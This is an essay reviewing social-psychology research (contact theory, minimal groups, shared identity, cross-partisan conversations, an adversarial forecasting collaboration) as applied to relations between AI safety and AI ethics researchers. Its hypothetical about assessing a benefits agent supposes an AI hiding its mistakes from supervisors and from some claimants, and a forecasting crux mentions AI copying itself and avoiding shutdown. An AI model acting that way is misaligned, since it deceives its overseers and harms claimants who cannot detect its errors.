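Safety and ethics researchers at an AI company may work together happily and speak well of each other's fields because of who chose to work there, rather than because they share a workplace. Ethics researchers who consider AI companies illegitimate will not have applied, and those who joined a mixed team may have liked the other community from the start.

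Comparing researchers in mixed teams with everyone else can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Of 200 researchers, 100 are open to the other community and rate it 8 out of 10, while 100 are wary and rate it 4. If 80 of the open researchers and 20 of the wary ones join mixed teams, and working together changes nobody's mind, the average rating will be 7.2 in the mixed teams and 4.8 among everyone else. The 2.4-point difference comes entirely from who joined.

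Following people over time does not by itself solve the problem. Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence*, examined 31 sets of surveys that had questioned the same people at least three times, 33,348 people in all. Psychologists usually analyse such data by testing whether people with more contact in one survey have better attitudes in the next, after accounting for their attitudes in the first. Analysed this way, the data indicated that contact improved attitudes. But a stable trait can affect both contact and attitudes in every survey. For example, people with authoritarian views tend to avoid and dislike outgroups year after year.

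When Friehs and colleagues used two methods that control better for such traits, they found no effect of contact over time. People with more contact still had more favourable attitudes than people with less, but when someone's contact rose above their usual level, their attitudes did not improve afterwards. These were ordinary changes in daily life, not organised programmes, so the result does not contradict the small benefits found in randomized experiments. But it means surveys of people who chose their own contact are poor evidence that contact works.

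Most of what is known about contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers concerns people who chose that contact. Co-authors chose each other, IASEAI attendees decided to go, and many researchers who have used the vocabulary of both fields may have had broad interests from the start.

### Separating selection from effect

The surest way to separate the two is to assign partners at random. A funder could invite people from both communities to apply for six-month research projects, telling them that it will choose their partners. After a first survey, it would randomly assign some applicants a partner from the other community and the rest a partner from their own. Both kinds of pair would receive the same money and time, just as every team in Mousa's league received three newcomers. Apart from chance variation, any later difference in attitudes between the two groups of applicants would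 then be due to the partner's community.

The funder could also vary how much the partners need each other. Half of the pairs of each kind would write one paper that both partners must approve, and the other half would write two separate papers on a shared topic. If mixed pairs grew friendlier only when they wrote one paper, mutual dependence would matter more than contact.

The surveys should ask applicants separately about their project partner, other people they met from the partner's community, and that community as a whole. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a new friendship for reconciliation between groups. Behavior matters as much as survey answers, so six months after the projects end, the funder could record whom participants invite to workshops or choose as co-authors, and whether they still disparage the other community in public.

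An experiment with volunteers would leave out the most hostile researchers, because they would not apply. A large employer could reach more of them by randomizing something that nobody volunteers for, such as desk assignments, as Elwert and colleagues did with school seating. This would still miss people who refuse to work for AI companies.

The main practical obstacle is sample size. By a common rule of thumb, the number of people a study needs per group when it randomizes individuals is about 16 divided by the square of the expected effect in standard deviations. If contact had an effect of 0.4, as the older research suggests, 100 people per group would be enough. For an effect of 0.1, which is closer to what registered experiments have found, the study would need 1,600 per group, or 3,200 in total. That is about 70% of the 4,564 regular authors in Roytburg and Miller's study of both fields.

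A fellowship with 20 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger, more than twice the average in even the most optimistic review. If it found no change, contact might still have helped a little. Several funders could get a more useful answer by running the same design and pooling their results.

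## Group identity and the effect of a shared label

A fellowship that pairs AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers could list each member under one of the two fields or call everyone a "responsible AI fellow". Social identity theorists expect this choice to matter because they think people favour their own group even when the groups have nothing to compete for. Some of their experiments also suggest that a badly chosen shared name can make relations worse.

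### Tajfel's minimal groups

The psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether people would discriminate between groups that had no history, no contact and no conflict of interest. In *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971) had boys of 14 and 15 guess how many dots they saw on a screen or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately that he was, for example, an "overestimator" or a member of the "Klee group", but they had assigned the groups at random (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, *Minimal Group Effect*). The boys did not know who else was in their group.

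Each boy then divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give anything to himself. For each pair he had a matrix, a double row of numbers from which he picked one column. Zuo, Chen and Zhao (2018), in *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism*, reproduce one of the original matrices:

| Own group | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
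|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other group | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

Each step to the right gives the ingroup member one more point and the outgroup member two more. A boy who only wanted his own group to earn as much as possible would choose 19 and 25, which also gives the largest total. A boy who wanted equality would choose 13 each. Choosing 7 and 1 gives the ingroup member 12 fewer points than choosing 19 and 25, and its only advantage is that it puts the ingroup member furthest ahead, by six points.

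Tajfel and Turner report that beating the other group influenced choices more than earning the most for the ingroup. Fairness also mattered, and a single choice can reflect both motives. A boy who picks 11 points for a member of his own group and 9 for an outgroup member gives up eight points for his own group's member to put him two ahead. Participants also gave less to outgroup members when both recipients came from the outgroup, even though giving more would not have taken anything from the ingroup. In 1973 Tajfel and Michael Billig found the same favouritism when they told participants that the groups had been assigned at random.

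Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found the effect in all 20 countries tested, though its strength varied. They also report that people discriminate more when they believe they chose their group. Researchers choose their field, so in this respect the experiments may understate how strongly they would favour people in their own field.

### Bias without a prize

Tajfel and Turner explained these results by assuming that people want to think well of themselves, that their self-image depends partly on the groups they belong to, and that they judge a group by comparing it with others. These assumptions imply that people want their group to do better than another on something they value. One group wins this comparison and the other loses, even when there is no prize. In the experiments, the boys could compare their groups only by money, so they used it to put their own group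 ahead.

The theory predicts rivalry between groups only when members identify with their group, the situation allows a comparison that matters to them, and the other group seems worth comparing with. Turner tested part of this with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and another's. He described the discussion as a measure of verbal intelligence. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own group's work more than science students did. In an experiment by Turner and Rupert Brown, children treated another group less fairly when its performance was relevant to their own.

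On Tajfel and Turner's account, safety researchers would compare themselves with ethics researchers more readily than with chip designers, because both communities claim to know how to prevent harm from AI. But Tajfel and Turner also expected people to act less as group members when they believe they can leave a group they are dissatisfied with and join another. A researcher can move from AI safety to AI ethics by writing one paper, and many have, so group membership should affect behavior less in this case.

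Favouring one's own group is also different from being hostile to another. The boys gave outsiders less money, but they did not insult or try to discredit them. Marilynn Brewer concluded from a 1979 review that people show bias more often by rating the ingroup higher than by rating the outgroup lower. Minimal groups may help to explain why a reviewer favours a paper from their own field, but they do not explain why anyone would accuse the other field of eugenics.

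### The objection from self-interest

Some critics suspected that the boys did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis, and that these few did not always act on it. They added that if a hint about groups was enough to make people compete, that would not explain why the same hint did not make them share equally.

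This reply does not settle how far the results apply outside the laboratory. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that people who divide money usually know something about merit or need. The boys knew only code numbers and groups. Hornsey (2008), in *Social identity theory*, finds it paradoxical that a theory known for its attention to social context came from experiments that removed it.

A more serious objection is that the experiments did not remove self-interest. Each boy would receive what the others gave him, so if he expected members of his own group to favour him, he had a reason to favour them. Zuo and colleagues describe this explanation, called bounded generalized reciprocity, and cite research in which favouritism disappeared when people's generosity to their own group could not affect their own payoff. If the explanation is right, members of minimal groups do share a material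 interest, and Tajfel's results are weaker evidence about self-image than they seem.

Zuo and colleagues' own experiment only partly supports each side. They divided 139 people in China into supposed underestimators and overestimators, and based each person's earnings on a random draw so that nobody could gain by trading favours. Participants still favoured their own group, but only if its members were not competing with each other. When the top scorer in each group could win an extra 10 yuan (about $1.50), the favouritism disappeared. In a second experiment, even strong identification with the group did not restore it.

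Reciprocity therefore cannot be the full explanation, unless people trade favours out of habit even when they gain nothing. But material interests clearly matter, even within a group. A safety researcher's closest competitors for a post are usually other safety researchers, so solidarity within each field may be weaker than minimal-group experiments suggest. Social identity theory's claim still holds to the extent that people can favour their own group without competing against another, but this does not mean they always will.

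### One team, two identities or two jobs

If the boundary between groups is part of the problem, one response is to replace it with a common ingroup identity, as Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio propose. Other psychologists recommend a dual identity, in which people think of themselves as members of both the wider group and their original group. In 1986, Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown argued for keeping the groups distinct and giving each its own role in a joint task.

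Suppose a regulator asks safety and ethics researchers to assess an AI agent that will decide benefit claims. With a common identity, they would all work as "the assessment team" without mentioning their fields. With a dual identity, they would belong to the team but also sign the report as safety or ethics researchers. With distinct roles, the ethics researchers might interview claimants while the safety researchers tested whether the agent hides mistakes from its supervisors, and the regulator would need both results. A common identity aims to merge the two groups, a dual identity partially merges them, and distinct roles aim to have them cooperate regularly.

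Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested a common identity on 360 American undergraduates. In each session two groups of three students separately ranked ten items salvaged from an imaginary plane crash by their value for survival in the winter woods. Each group gave itself a name. The experimenters then brought the six students together in one of three ways:

- As one group, they sat in alternating seats, chose a new name and agreed on one ranking. They could qualify for a $10 lottery by beating another six-person group.
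- As two groups, they sat on opposite sides, kept their names and competed with each other to qualify.
- As separate individuals, they sat at separate tables, took nicknames and competed alone.

Afterwards the students rated each other from 1 to 7 on likeability, honesty, cooperativeness and value to the discussion. They also said whom they would elect as leader in a real emergency. The table leaves out students who voted for themselves. Two of the five other people a student could vote for came from the student's original group, so unbiased voting would give that group 40% of the votes.

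| Condition | Average rating of original ingroup | Average rating of original outgroup | Gap | Votes for original ingroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 53% |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 54% |

The gap in ratings narrowed in both of the other conditions. Students in the one-group condition rated their former outgroup higher, while those treated as separate individuals rated everyone lower, especially their former ingroup. Anyone who asks researchers to forget their fields and "just be individuals" should expect something like this second result (bottom row).

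The name was one of several differences between the conditions. Students in the one-group condition also cooperated for a shared reward and were told they had won before they rated each other. Sherif could attribute the result to the joint task, and Worchel could attribute it to the success. Gaertner and colleagues answer that good feelings from winning should have raised ratings of the original ingroup too, but they did not. They also cite an earlier experiment in which all the groups cooperated and only the seating differed. Mixed seating made students feel more like one group and reduced bias in their votes for a leader.

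The students in these experiments gave up groups that were only minutes old. Established groups can react differently. In *Subgroup Relations*, Hornsey and Hogg (2000) studied humanities students and maths and science students at a university. In an experiment with 178 students, they varied whether the students were conscious of their faculty group, their shared identity as university students, both or neither. Bias was lowest when both identities were prominent and highest when only the shared one was. A second experiment with 135 students showed the same pattern.

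The usual explanation is that the shared label threatened something the students valued. When an experimenter treats a humanities student simply as a university student, the student may respond by insisting on what sets the humanities apart. *Superordinate and subgroup identification* (Stone, 2007) cites other research in which people's attachment to their original group changed how they reacted to a shared category. A merged name may therefore work least well for the researchers most committed to AI safety or AI ethics.

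Hornsey and Hogg also found that how people pictured the wider category mattered more to groups entirely within it than to groups that extended beyond it. A researcher who has worked only on AI has more at stake in what "responsible AI" comes to mean than an ethics researcher who is also a sociologist of medicine. The sociologist has an identity outside the label, and may not mind much if its meaning changes.

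The best-known experiment on distinct roles also involved arts and science students. Deschamps and Brown (1983), in *Superordinate goals and intergroup conflict*, gave 55 students a joint task with a substantial financial reward, in which the two groups had either similar or clearly different roles. The experimenters made it explicit to half of the students that the groups corresponded to their faculties, while to the other half the groups seemed arbitrary. Compared with different roles, similar roles led students to differentiate more strongly between the groups when the division by faculty was explicit, and to like the other group less when it was not.

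A shared goal with a real reward was not enough to keep the groups on good terms when both did the same kind of work. The study had about 14 students in each condition and needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but social identity theory predicts this result, because two groups doing the same job can see which does it better.

Distinct roles have a drawback in AI research that they did not have in the experiment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against collaborations based on "you handle fairness, we handle alignment", in which nobody asks how the parts interact. In the benefits case, the agent might hide its mistakes mainly from claimants who write poor English. The safety researchers could miss this because they test in standard English, and the ethics researchers could miss it because claimants do not know what the agent has hidden. Both groups could keep their separate roles and still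 catch the problem by designing the tests together.

### Ingroup projection

Dual identity preserves the original groups, but they can then disagree about which of them better represents the shared category. In 1999 Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel proposed that members of each group tend to take their own group as the model for the wider category, a tendency they called ingroup projection. The other group then looks like a poor example of that category. *Of Bikers, Teachers and Germans* (2004), by Sven Waldzus and colleagues, found that people tended to rate their own subgroup as more typical of the whole than the other subgroup's members rated it.

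An invented example shows why projection is hard to argue away. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher describe both fields and the ideal form of responsible AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What they rate | Technical rigour | Attention to people affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, according to both | 6 | 3 |
| AI ethics, according to both | 3 | 6 |
| Ideal responsible AI, according to the safety researcher | 6 | 4 |
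| Ideal responsible AI, according to the ethics researcher | 4 | 6 |

Psychologists measure projection by comparing profiles like these. If each pair of scores is a point on a graph, the safety researcher's ideal lies 1 unit from AI safety and √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, from AI ethics. The distances are reversed for the ethics researcher. The two agree completely about what each field is like and disagree only about the ideal for the umbrella field, so better information about the other's field would not resolve their disagreement. Each can sincerely conclude that the other's field falls short of a standard they both claim to share.

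The fields' histories suggest what each might project. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), describe a community that grew through web forums, career advice, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. Its members closely tied their moral convictions about catastrophic risk to the knowledge they produced. A researcher trained there may regard a numerical forecast of catastrophe as a normal contribution, while an ethics researcher may see a number without evidence behind it. Bristow and colleagues list such unsupported numbers among the complaints from AI ethics.

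There seems to be no equivalent study of how AI ethics recruits members, raises money and decides what counts as knowledge. The nearest work is *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues read papers from FAccT and AIES and judged that most dealt only shallowly with harm to marginalized groups. If that is right, ethics researchers who expect AI safety to treat such harm in depth are holding it to ideals that most papers in their own field don't meet.

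### "Responsible", "sociotechnical" and "safety"

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use "responsible AI" as a "pragmatic umbrella term" for efforts to make AI safe, ethical and beneficial to society. Companies had already given the word "responsible" narrower meanings. At Google, Microsoft and Meta, teams with "responsible AI" in their name or remit worked largely on fairness and other problems in existing products. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is about catastrophic risks from more capable models. A researcher in AI safety or AI ethics could therefore take "responsible AI" to mean their own field's work with the other's added on. However, the names companies give their teams and policies may reflect marketing or law more than how researchers see themselves.

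"Sociotechnical" usually signals an approach closer to AI ethics, in which researchers study a system together with the people and institutions around it. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) that "only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI". They accepted the goal of safety and recognized both current and potential dangers. But the word "only" makes one community's methods the standard for everyone, so technical work on its own looks deficient. A safety researcher could do the same in reverse by calling interviews and case studies mere background to the real engineering.

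The phrase can also cover both. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a "sociotechnical" evaluation of safety with three layers: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and its effects on society. Tests of dangerous capabilities fit in the first layer and studies of social harm in the third. This comes close to Hewstone and Brown's distinct roles, provided that nobody treats one layer as the only serious one.

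Researchers on both sides have fought over who gets to define "safety". Eliezer Yudkowsky began calling work against extinction "AI notkilleveryoneism", a deliberately ugly name, because so many people were using "AI safety" for other things. On the other side, the title *Whose Safety?* implies that the safety community has claimed a word that belongs to everyone AI can harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe struggles over "who counts as doing 'real' safety or 'serious' ethics".

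The other available words are no more neutral. Bristow and colleagues note that effective altruism and longtermism are themselves positions in moral philosophy, so the word "ethics" doesn't belong only to AI ethics. They write that calling a biased decision about someone's job a "misalignment" sounds euphemistic. "Near term" can imply that people who work on present harms are short-sighted, and "long term" can sound self-congratulatory.

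These quotations fit ingroup projection, but they do not prove it. Yudkowsky may put extinction at the centre of safety because he thinks it likely, and Lazar and Nelson may favour sociotechnical work because they think it prevents more harm. Projection would be the better explanation if, among researchers with the same views about the risks, those who identified more strongly with their field saw it as more typical of responsible AI. Nobody appears to have collected the ratings needed to test this.

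Hornsey and Hogg's results favour a name that mentions both fields, as IASEAI's does, over one that covers both without naming either. But such a name cannot prevent projection, because members can still disagree about which field matters more. They will see whose standards apply in practice from the conference programme, the reviewers and the prizes.

### The cost of harmony for a weaker group

A shared label can also create false expectations. In *The Irony of Harmony*, Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009) assigned people to groups with more or less power and had the groups discuss either what they had in common or how they differed. The more powerful group then distributed course credits, according to an Association for Psychological Science press release, also titled *The Irony of Harmony*. Members of the weaker group expected fairer treatment after discussing what they had in common than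 after discussing differences, but the more powerful group did not meet those expectations.

In a second study, Saguy and colleagues surveyed Israeli Arabs. Those who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer gave less support to social change. These are correlations, so people who already saw little need for change may have found it easier to make Jewish friends. The experiment avoids this problem, but it measured expectations about a few credits, not political demands.

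Applying this to AI requires saying which community is weaker, and the answer depends on the measure:

- **Philanthropic money.** AI ethics appears weaker, going by the grants and pledges of 2025.
- **Academic institutions.** AI safety is weaker, since it has no equivalent of FAccT or AIES.
- **Number of regular authors.** The two are roughly equal in Roytburg and Miller's data.
- **Access to power.** Bristow and colleagues record complaints from AI ethics that safety advocates have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. Some people in AI safety dispute that there is an imbalance of resources at all.

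The measure of power closest to Saguy's experiment is which group decides what the other receives. By this measure, ethics researchers are the weaker group in a joint programme paid for by a safety funder, even if they are the more senior academics. A young safety researcher is in the weaker position in a university department where ethics professors make the appointments.

Suppose a safety funder opens a joint institute with a friendly retreat, where everyone discovers that they distrust the same companies and worry about many of the same failures. The ethics researchers might leave expecting a fair share of the budget and decide not to insist on one. If the funder then spends most of the money on catastrophic risk, the ethics researchers will have missed their best chance to bargain, and may feel more deceived than they would have after a frank argument. Hostility would have fallen for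 a few months, but the ethics researchers would end up with a better-founded grievance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own methods or priorities. For example, an institute could add "ethical" to its name and keep running the same projects.

The groups can still hold friendly meetings, but Saguy and colleagues' results are a reason to discuss differences there too, including differences in money and authority, and to agree on how to divide the budget before anyone relies on goodwill. The weaker group could also have a vote on spending, so that its fair treatment would not depend on the stronger group's feelings toward it.

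## Whether findings about other groups apply to researchers

Most experiments on group conflict have studied schoolboys, students, sportsmen and factory workers. None of these people joined their group because of what they believed about a technology, as many researchers in AI safety and AI ethics did. Anyone who uses the experiments to predict relations between the two communities relies on four premises:

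1. The two communities are groups of the kind the theories describe.
2. The hostility between them comes from how the groups stand towards each other, rather than from what their members believe about AI.
3. Contact works between people who differ in opinion, as it sometimes does between people who differ in ethnicity, religion or caste.
4. Reconciliation would be a good thing.

The last premise is a value judgement. The theories could correctly predict what would reconcile the communities without showing that anyone should try.

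### Are the two communities groups?

Sherif defined a group as people who have "more or less definite interdependent status and role relationships" and who share values or norms that regulate their behaviour in matters important to the group. The Rattlers and the Eagles each developed such relationships and norms within a week.

A single laboratory or institute also fits the definition, but a whole research community fits it less well. Nobody leads AI ethics, and a philosopher who writes about consent may never depend on an engineer who audits facial recognition. Norms are easier to find, since Bristow and colleagues report that the communities have distinct cultures and norms. They also report that many members have never interacted in any depth.

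Sherif also counted actions as relations between groups only when people act as members of their groups. The theories therefore apply to a reviewer who rejects a safety paper because "these people are all effective altruists", but not to one who rejects it because its sample is too small, which is a judgement about the paper.

Sherif thought that in large groups, people's picture of the outgroup depends heavily on communication, especially the mass media. This probably holds for researchers who have never met anyone from the other community. A journalist who describes two warring camps may strengthen a boundary that many researchers cross in their own work. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, instead describes a debate among many competing voices and ideologies.

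Realistic conflict theory requires groups whose members gain or lose together, such as two institutes that apply for one grant. Social identity theory requires much less, since the boys in Tajfel's experiments knew which group they belonged to but had no roles or norms and did not know who else was in their group. Neither theory predicts much about a researcher who has published in both fields and identifies with neither.

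### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

Roytburg and Miller describe a "growing schism" between AI safety and AI ethics, and contrast it with the close collaboration one might expect from people who all want to prevent harm. Emily Bender rejects the word "schism" in a 2023 post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", arguing that the two were never a single field.

The fields' histories support this objection. AI ethics grew out of research on the social effects of algorithms. Bristow and colleagues trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, which people worried about existential risk later took up. A few researchers have always worked on both sets of problems, but the communities developed separately.

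The theories do not require the two groups to have once been one, however. The Rattlers and the Eagles became hostile after starting as strangers. In the camps of 1949 and 1953, Sherif's team did divide boys who had become friends, and hostility developed in the first camp but not the second. Realistic conflict theory predicts hostility when groups want things that only one of them can have, whether or not they share a past.

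Bender's objection applies more strongly to some of the remedies. These communities were never united, so the word "reconciliation" is misleading if it suggests a return to earlier friendship. Merging them into one group would require persuading people to join something new, and some would refuse on principle. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, either existing or soon to exist. For a researcher who agrees, "we all work on AI" is a poor basis for a common identity because it assumes that such a set exists.

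The label "responsible AI" would meet similar resistance. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call it an "untenable middle ground" to recognize the harms of these systems but still hold that they can be used responsibly. The paper is about the use of AI products and does not cover safety researchers, but someone who shares its view is unlikely to welcome an umbrella term that treats responsible AI as possible.

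### Conflict between groups or between beliefs

Sherif wanted to show that hostility does not require hostile or damaged people. He cited a count of wars fought between 1850 and 1941, which listed 20 for Britain, nine for Japan, eight for Germany and seven for the United States. He attributed Britain's total to the relations involved in holding an empire, rather than to personal frustration or to how people in Britain treated each other.

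Sherif's summer camp studies showed that people who agree about most things can become enemies. Sherif chose boys who had no serious disagreements to begin with, so the studies could not show that disagreement is unimportant.

AI researchers choose their own groups, partly based on what they believe. Someone who expects AI systems to escape human control has a reason to enter AI safety, while someone who considers this a fantasy but has seen an algorithm deny people benefits has a reason to enter AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues call disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI "one of the root differences" between the communities. In their account, this disagreement fuels later disputes about how to divide resources, whether one side's gain is the other's loss, and whether people who warn of rogue AI are sincere.

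That last dispute shows how a factual belief can produce hostility without any group loyalty. An ethics researcher who is certain that extinction from AI is impossible may wonder why intelligent people keep warning about it, and may easily suspect them of seeking money or being self-important. A safety researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely may likewise wonder why people dismiss the risk, and decide that they are protecting their status.

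Shared interests do not necessarily prevent such disputes. In the working paper *Why They Disagree*, researchers analysed arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast and separated their definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. They note that "doomers" and "boomers" remain divided although both want AI to benefit humanity and to avoid catastrophe. These camps differ from AI safety and AI ethics, but their division is one more reason to doubt that a shared goal settles a disagreement about facts.

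A defender of the group theories can reply that loyalty makes beliefs harder to change. Sherif cites the psychologist Gardner Murphy's research in India, where being a good Hindu or a good Muslim included believing the worst of the other religion and ignoring favourable information about it. Sherif adds that children acquire prejudices by learning their own group's norms, even without a bad experience with the outgroup. A doctoral student might learn to look down on the other field in much the same way, from jokes at lunch and from noticing which opinions embarrass a supervisor.

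Bristow and colleagues describe a related process, ideological sorting, in which people's opinions become bundled into mutually exclusive packages. Sorting reduces the number of "surprising validators", people whose support for a claim carries weight because others expected them to reject it. An ethics researcher who warned about loss of control would be a surprising validator. If colleagues treat that warning as disloyal, both communities lose some of the people best able to explain one community to the other.

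Belief and loyalty can also work together. Suppose that students who later join safety groups put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10% on average, and those who later join ethics groups put it at 4%. If the averages are still 10% and 4% three years after they join, the students sorted themselves by belief and their groups had little effect on the averages. If the averages have moved to 20% and 1%, something after they joined widened the gap.

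| Possible test | Expected result if belief comes first | Expected result if loyalty comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Survey students before they choose a field and for several years afterwards | Their views differ from the start and change little | Their views move apart after they join |
| Show researchers the same argument under the name of a safety or an ethics author | Ratings depend on the argument | Ratings depend on the author's community |
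| Follow ethics researchers who begin to take loss of control seriously | They become friendlier to AI safety | They stay hostile and give other reasons |

In the first test, students' views might diverge because they read different evidence rather than out of loyalty to their group. A fairer comparison would use applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place in a research group, since both sets should start with similar views. In the second test, an author's name can be legitimate evidence when readers cannot check a claim, so the argument should be one they can check in full, such as a short statistical analysis.

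No one appears to have run these tests on the two communities. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that differing beliefs cause at least part of the hostility. In that case, a superordinate goal or a friendly meeting could reduce the hostility that loyalty adds, but leave the original disagreement in place.

### Conversations between political opponents

A Hindu factory worker can befriend a Muslim colleague without conceding anything about religion, because their work doesn't involve religion. But AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about the work itself. Supporters of rival political parties are a closer comparison, since they also choose their group partly based on their opinions.

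In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (2022), Santoro and Broockman paired American Democrats with Republicans they did not know for video calls, to test whether the calls would reduce affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party's supporters. They avoid the word "prejudice" because people choose their party but not their race.

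In the first experiment, 478 people each talked for about 12 minutes with a stranger from the other party about their idea of a perfect day. The software told only a random portion of the pairs that they supported different parties. Because the conversations were otherwise much the same, any difference came from learning that the stranger was a political opponent. People who had been told felt 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters on a "feeling thermometer" than people who hadn't. Santoro and Broockman calculate that this would reverse more than two decades of growing dislike, but the effect was gone three months later.

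The second experiment, with 338 people, added two political topics. Some pairs discussed what they liked about their own party, and others discussed what they disliked about the opposing party. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to pairs who discussed a perfect day without learning each other's party.

| Topic | Experiment | When measured | Effect on warmth towards the other party's voters |
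|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect day | First | Straight after | +0.34 |
| Perfect day | First | Three months later | −0.02 |
| Perfect day | Second | Straight after | +0.41 |
| Faults of the other party | Second | Straight after | +0.15, not statistically significant |
| Strengths of one's own party | Second | Straight after | Not statistically significant |

Conversations about the disagreement did not detectably make people warmer toward the other side. This is discouraging for contact between researchers, who are likely to talk about AI when they meet. They might get on well at a dinner where nobody mentions extinction or bias, but the first experiment suggests that the effect could fade within months.

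The political prompts also reminded people of their party, besides inviting them to disagree, and Santoro and Broockman acknowledge that this reminder could explain the result. They also found that discussing the other party's faults went better than they had expected. Pairs who did this talked for a median of 17.9 minutes, about four minutes longer than the others, and afterwards rated conversation across party lines as more important. In many recordings, people agreed with criticism of their own party. When people praised their own party, their partners felt less listened to.

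A workshop could use this by pairing safety researchers with ethics researchers, without an audience, and asking each what is wrong with the other's field. A safety researcher might agree that some forecasts of catastrophe have little evidence behind them, and an ethics researcher might agree that colleagues have been too quick to dismiss new capabilities. This is speculation from one unexpected result, but it would be easy to try.

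In the first experiment, even the successful conversations did not clearly improve any of nine outcomes relevant to democracy, including support for cooperation between the parties in Congress. A safety researcher could likewise come to enjoy an ethics researcher's company and still refuse to support a bill on biased hiring software.

Another study is more encouraging about how long the benefit lasts. CIVICA's *Bridging the divide*, a summary of a research seminar, describes an experiment in which the effect of a conversation across party lines lasted three months. People had expected such conversations to be uncomfortable, but enjoyed them as much as talking to someone from their own side. The Fulcrum's *Reducing hostility with cross-party conversations* covers a 2019 study of more than 500 people around Philadelphia, in which hostility fell by almost 20%. Participants first read an article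 about how much the parties agree on, so the conversation may not account for the whole reduction.

All these studies recruited volunteers, and few voters have careers that depend on their opinions. Activists are more like researchers in this respect. Kalla and Broockman studied three campaigns from the inside in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists*. They argue that persuading voters can make activists less hostile, because the activists hear other people's perspectives. But activists who canvass voters seldom meet professional rivals competing for the same grant.

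### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The political experiments measured liking, but researchers in AI also need to know whether long and serious contact changes what people believe. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study or analysis to clarify or settle their dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes one that ran in spring 2023.

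The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, both groups read, argued online, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

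| Median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group moved, and many participants said that arguments from the project had not caused their change. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. Participants also did not expect events to close it soon. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants' estimates implied that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap.

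Some of the dispute was about timing. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from what more intelligent species have done to less intelligent ones.

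Another of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Loyalty could explain this, because people may wait for their own side's approval before changing their own minds. But people could also sensibly treat their peers' judgement as evidence. The project cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The institute did not draw its participants from the AI ethics community. Unlike many ethics researchers, its sceptics thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (their median forecast was 90%). The institute also recorded participants' forecasts but not their feelings about each other, so nobody knows whether the two sides liked each other more at the end. The project does show that people can work together for weeks and understand each other but still disagree.

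The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked some forecasts from an earlier tournament that led to the collaboration. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers predictions that 169 superforecasters and experts made in 2022. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Neither side can therefore cite its record as a reason to trust its forecasts for 2100. The institute does not appear to have questioned the collaboration's 22 participants again, although AI has advanced far since 2023 and the sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

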